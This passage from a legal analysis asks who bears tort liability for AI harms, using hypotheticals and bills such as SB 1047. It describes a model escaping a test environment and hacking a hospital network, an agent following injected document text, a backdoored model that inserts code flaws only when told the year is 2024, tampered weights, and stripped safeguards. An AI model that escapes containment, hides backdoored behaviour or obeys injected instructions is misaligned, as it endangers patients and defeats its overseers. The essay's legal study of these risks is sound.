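Krook lists prompt injection among the ways an agent can commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. This gap in responsibility is smaller in tort law. The patient's family has to show only that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the overdose, not that anyone at the developer or the pharmacy intended it. In the European Union, where a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective, the family would not have to prove carelessness.

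### Tampered weights

An intruder who gains access to a model's weights can change them instead of copying them. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger by editing an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, while leaving its other answers mostly unchanged. Suppose an intruder makes a similar change to a medical model on the developer's server, so that it recommends a fatal dose of one drug. The developer releases the model without noticing the change, and a patient dies from that dose.

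The careless act was a security lapse, but the developer distributed the altered model. The patient's family can sue for a manufacturing defect because the developer released weights that differed from the ones it intended. Under the third *Restatement*, a manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care.

The same break-in therefore has very different legal consequences depending on what the intruder did. If he copied the weights and attacked the hospital, the hospital must prove that the developer's security was careless. If he altered them and the developer released the result, the patient's family need not prove carelessness, as long as the court treats the model as a product. This difference is defensible because the developer could have compared the files with a trusted copy before release, while its customers had no way to do so.

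The defect must exist when the product leaves the seller's control. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman had died from a Tylenol capsule that someone had laced with cyanide. A federal court in New York ruled for the manufacturer because the tampering took place after the capsules had left the company. A developer that publishes sound weights is in a similar position if a stranger alters them and uploads the result elsewhere. The developer can help people detect such copies by publishing a digital fingerprint of the original files.

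The victim of an altered public copy of a model may have nobody to sue. Choi (2025) explains in *Tainted Source Code* that attacks through shared code have risen sharply, but the law is hard to enforce against open-source contributors because their contributions are free, noncommercial, scattered and often anonymous. The company that built the altered model into a medical app is a better target for a lawsuit, since it chose the file and could have checked where it came from.

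Testing the model's answers might not reveal the change. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert flaws when told it was 2024, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Comparing the model's files with a clean copy would reveal tampering on the server, but if the attacker had corrupted the training data, the developer would have no clean copy to compare.

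### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives access to everyone, including people it would never accept as customers. Publishing the weights can be described as either giving up custody of a dangerous thing or releasing a dangerous product, so the careless-act test does not help separate the two liabilities.

The distribution test depends on the developer's motive. Under the third *Restatement*, supplying a product for free counts as commercial if it promotes some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company that publishes a model for business reasons, such as making models cheap so that people spend more on its related products. Product liability arguably applies to that company, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to a developer with no such motive, even if both models cause the same injury by encouraging a teenager to harm himself.

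Negligence law applies regardless of a developer's motive unless a court makes an exception. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues against an exception for open-source developers. He traces the idea that they deserve special protection to charitable immunity, a rule under which charities did not have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness. American courts once used it to protect nonprofit hospitals, but most states have abandoned it. Choi accepts that free models benefit the public, but he doesn't think this should exempt their developers from liability, since a charity also has to pay if its driver carelessly hits a pedestrian.

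Choi's argument establishes that publishers must take care, but it does not establish that publishing a model is itself careless. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that current proposals would discourage developers from publishing their best models. It lists California, New York and Rhode Island among the places that have tried to make developers liable for other people's misuse or modifications. The concern is reasonable because publishers have no control over the copies of their models.

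Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable if someone else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently. Removing safeguards should not count as such a change, because developers know that people can do it cheaply. If a criminal spends months teaching a harmless translation model to attack hospitals, the developer is much less responsible for the attack.

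Product liability could also lead juries to weigh the wrong interests. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding whether to train an open-weight model so that it cannot help anyone start a pandemic. That training would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists. Product liability law developed to protect buyers and users, such as these biologists, while negligence law covers everyone the release foreseeably endangers.

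| Case | Careless act | Did the developer distribute the harmful copy? | Precaution that might have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Poor storage: security lapse | No, so negligence only | Better server security |
| Jailbreak | Poor identity check or weak safeguards: could be either | Yes, if online access counts | Identity check or more skeptical model |
| Escape | Poor containment: security lapse | No, so negligence only | Isolated test environment or clearer instructions |
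| Prompt injection | Agent that obeys text in documents: harmful output | Yes | Better training or limits on the agent's powers |
| Tampered weights | Poor storage: security lapse | Yes, so strict liability is possible | Comparing the files before release |
| Open-weight release | Publishing a dangerous model: both | Yes, if the motive was commercial | Withholding the weights or leaving out dangerous abilities |

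The distribution test gives the clearest answers and is the only one that existing law requires, but it is a poor guide to blame, as the tampering case shows. The precaution test is almost useless for dividing cases, because several different measures would often have prevented the harm. The hospital would still use the same reasoning to prove carelessness. A sensible court would use the distribution test only to decide whether a product liability claim is available, and let the jury consider every careless act under negligence.

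### Different rules for different harms

In their 2026 article *Untangling AI Liability*, Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey offer a more ambitious way to divide AI cases. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. Although Sharkey defends product liability for AI, she and Abraham reject treating every AI system as a product, treating every one as a service, or giving all of them an immunity like Section 230.

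Over centuries, courts have moved from many special rules toward one general standard of care, and Abraham and Sharkey want to reverse that movement for AI. They argue that not knowing how a model produces its answers is a smaller obstacle than most people think, because a jury can decide whether a company's conduct was reasonable, or whether a design was defective, without that knowledge.

The proposal works well when the uses are very different. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist and a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone have little in common, and the law already has separate rules for car defects and defamation. The hospital's cases are harder because the use and the harm are the same in all three. Each time, the model hacked a network and a patient died, and the cases differ only in how this came about. The proposal would need a further rule for events that begin with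 a security lapse, and the distribution requirement already provides one.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, also favors different rules for different uses. For some kinds of AI, he proposes a federal compensation system modeled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no state tort claims for the harms it covers. For financial and legal AI, he would rely on existing tort law and the duties of loyalty that professional advisers owe. If the federal system covered medical AI, the family in the tampering case could bring a state tort claim only if a fatal dose caused by an intruder was not a covered harm.

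Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by making negligence the main rule for all claims. This would leave some victims worse off, because they would have to prove carelessness, which a manufacturing defect claim would not require. When a security lapse leads to a harmful output, his approach is more practical, since the jury can look at the developer's conduct as a whole.

### California's SB 1047

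In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that put both failures under one duty. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

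The duty covered a model's whole life. Before training, the developer had to have reasonable protection against unauthorized access and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, it had to test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. It had to report the theft or escape of weights within 72 hours if the incident increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. California's present law requires reports of such incidents only after a death or injury.

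Under SB 1047, either a security lapse or a harmful output could have shown a lack of reasonable care, so the attorney general would not have needed to decide which of them began a catastrophic attack. The bill had separate instructions for security and testing but made them parts of one obligation. Victims could not have sued directly under it.

The bill also covered altered copies, and critics objected that developers would be responsible for what strangers did to their models. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning and used enough computing power, in which case that person became responsible. The exact figure was arbitrary, but the threshold gave a workable answer to Choi's problem about retrained models, because responsibility would shift when someone rebuilt a model but not when they removed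 its safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, so it would miss small models in dangerous uses and burden large ones in harmless uses. He did not object to combining security and outputs in one bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no general duty of reasonable care.

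### What the label changes

Whether a case is labeled a security lapse or a harmful output affects what the plaintiff must prove. A family with a manufacturing defect claim does not have to show carelessness, while a hospital suing over a theft does. The difference is smaller for design defects, because the risk-utility test is close to negligence. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design sound and also find that the company had designed it negligently. After a jailbreak, the hospital should therefore present the missing identity check as a separate act of carelessness. If it challenges only the model's design and the jury finds the design sound, it may lose both its defect claim and its negligence claim.

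Treating an AI model as a product can also disadvantage victims who never used it. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that had made and sold the fertilizer in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the product claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that followed this reasoning after a jailbreak would look at what subscribers expected, although the only subscriber involved was the attacker, and the model did what he wanted. The appeals court also rejected the negligence claim because it considered the bombing unforeseeable. A developer that has tested its model's hacking ability would have more trouble arguing that an attack was unforeseeable.

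More companies can be sued in a product case. The family in the tampering case could sue the developer, the company that built the medical app and anyone who resold it, without showing that any of them was careless. In the theft case, the hospital can sue only those whose own carelessness contributed, such as the developer, a data center operator or an outside tester.

Disclaimers matter less in product cases involving injuries. Under the third *Restatement*, a seller's disclaimer does not bar a product liability claim for injuries caused by a new product. By contrast, courts often enforce clear waivers of negligence claims, such as those gyms and ski resorts use, though they are less willing to enforce them for essential services. If a customer dies after following a chatbot's advice, treating the chatbot as a product may therefore let the family avoid a $100 cap on damages.

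The free speech defense applies mostly to outputs. A developer cannot plausibly claim a constitutional right to leave a server unguarded, and the hospital's complaint would be about the server, not the model's outputs. Open-weight release is a harder case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could make the same argument about published weights, although nobody can read billions of numbers for their meaning. Even if that argument succeeded, the government could still regulate the dangerous effects of code, as the court recognized.

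### Dividing the damages

When a criminal and a careless company both contribute to an injury, the law determines how much each one pays. Suppose the patient's family proves $3 million in financial losses and $5 million for the loss of a loved one, and the jury assigns 75 percent of the responsibility to the attacker, who has no money, and 25 percent to the developer.

| Rule | The developer pays |
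|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $2 million |
| California's rule for negligence | $4.25 million |
| The third *Restatement*'s rule for failing to prevent a crime | $8 million |

In California, a careless defendant may have to pay all of a victim's financial losses but only its own share of the non-financial ones. An appeals court applied this rule in *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991) to a bar whose customer was attacked in its parking lot. The jury had assigned 75 percent of the blame to the attacker and 20 percent to the bar.

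Under the third *Restatement*, someone who fails to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. This rule fits the custody duty almost exactly, because the purpose of guarding weights is to keep them from criminals. The rule is fairer in such cases because, without it, the careless guardian would pay less the worse the thief's conduct was. The rule could also apply after a jailbreak if the developer's safeguards were meant to stop that kind of attack. It would not apply if a chatbot gave bad medical advice and no criminal was involved.

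The label matters between companies too. In the pharmacy case, the developer and the pharmacy would probably each blame the other for the agent's excessive powers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, released by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026, that would make the developer and the company using the AI jointly liable if both contributed. The family could then collect its full damages from whichever company could pay. The draft would also let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, recover financial losses, and avoid contract terms that unreasonably limited liability. The label would lose several of its consequences for claims that the draft covered.

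### Insurance

Insurers separated liability for security lapses from liability for harmful products long before the first AI lawsuits. Cyber policies typically cover a company's costs of responding to a computer break-in, as well as claims that its poor security exposed other people's data. Most exclude bodily injury and damage to physical property. Commercial general liability policies cover both, including when the company's products cause them, but generally do not treat electronic data as property.

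The developer could be uninsured for the harm caused by the theft. Its cyber policy may pay to investigate the break-in but exclude the patient's death and the ruined pumps. Its general liability policy covers deaths, but the insurer may refuse to pay under an exclusion for data-related claims. After the jailbreak, the parties might argue about whether an online model is a "product" under the policy, a question also disputed in the courts. Technology companies also buy errors and omissions insurance for services that fail, which suits the unfit tax figure better than the overdose.

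New exclusions for AI have made this worse for policyholders. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A narrower form removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, so a company would lose cover for a claim that its chatbot defamed someone but keep it for a claim over a fatal overdose. Another form applies to separate product liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for management and professional liability policies, which removes cover for claims based on any use, deployment or development of AI.

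These exclusions do not distinguish between security lapses and harmful outputs. The broad Verisk form applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and courts usually read those words broadly. An insurer could argue that an attack using stolen model weights arises out of generative AI just as much as a chatbot's bad advice does. The developer could reply that the loss arose out of a burglary, but that argument is weak when the AI itself was stolen. A developer's coverage depends on its own policy, since insurers can choose whether to add the forms and large companies negotiate their terms.

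### Shields for one kind of claim

Some proposals would protect developers from one kind of claim but not the other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

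The proposal would block the hospital's claim after the jailbreak, because the attacker was a customer. It should not block a claim after the escape, which involved no misuse. The developer would also remain liable for careless storage, because a thief is not a customer. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the pharmacy was the customer but a stranger misused its agent. If the law adopted the proposal, lawyers would often dispute who counts as a user.

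Ball has a good reason for limiting the protection to misuse, since a developer can control its own servers and tests but not everything its customers do. The certification would still cover more than misuse, because he wants the private bodies to oversee a company's internal models and general approach to security. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls ordinary lawsuits the "stick" and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure the "carrot". The "net" is a compensation scheme that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. If lawmakers want to shield developers from misuse claims, they should add such a scheme, since the hospital would otherwise lose its only solvent defendant after a jailbreak.

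The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, sets a different boundary. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use for their clients, if the developer publishes information about the model and its limits. A doctor who relied on the tool would remain responsible to the patient. The bill does not mention stolen or escaped models, so negligence claims over them would survive. The tampered medical model would be hard to classify, because the developer would call the fatal dose an error by the tool and the family would call it the result of a break-in. The bill does not appear to have advanced.

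Some officials oppose any liability shield. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". He was responding to incidents in which models hacked other companies during tests. His phrase covers outputs more obviously than storage, but he plainly did not mean to excuse the test failures.

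### Federal bills that would override state law

Tort law is mainly state law, so Congress could also remove claims by overriding it (preemption). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and later proposals are narrower.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would for three years override state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would override state rules on what developers do before deployment but not on how people use AI. General privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would also survive. The draft could affect special liability laws in the opposite way to Ball's proposal. A state law imposing strict liability for escapes from tests would probably be overridden, while a law about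 chatbots that harm users might survive.

Ordinary negligence law is harder to classify. It is not a statute and does not mention AI, but a verdict that a developer should have isolated its test environment in effect imposes a requirement on how the company builds models. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred injured patients' negligence and strict liability claims. The decision depended on the statute's wording and on federal approval of the device's design. Congress can prevent this reading by expressly preserving common-law claims.

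Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is worded differently and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Act would preserve generally applicable law. Negligence law is centuries old and generally applicable, so the hospital's claims should survive whichever route the model took. The hospital would mainly lose state safety laws like SB 53, which it could use only as evidence anyway.

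*The FRONTIER Act*, the bill text that Trahan's office published, contains a definition that could mislead a jury. Under it, mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Hand's test instead compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent. A very useful model could therefore satisfy the bill's definition even if the developer had skipped a cheap lock on the server. If the bill becomes law, a developer would want to cite compliance as evidence of care, and the hospital should point out this difference.

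Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Under the outline she released on November 19, federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text is not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and that Obernolte, a Republican, has not endorsed the changes.

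Senate negotiators had a separate draft in September but had not published its text. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. A duty that applies only to design would not cover careless storage of a model, unless the final wording treats the model's security as part of its design.
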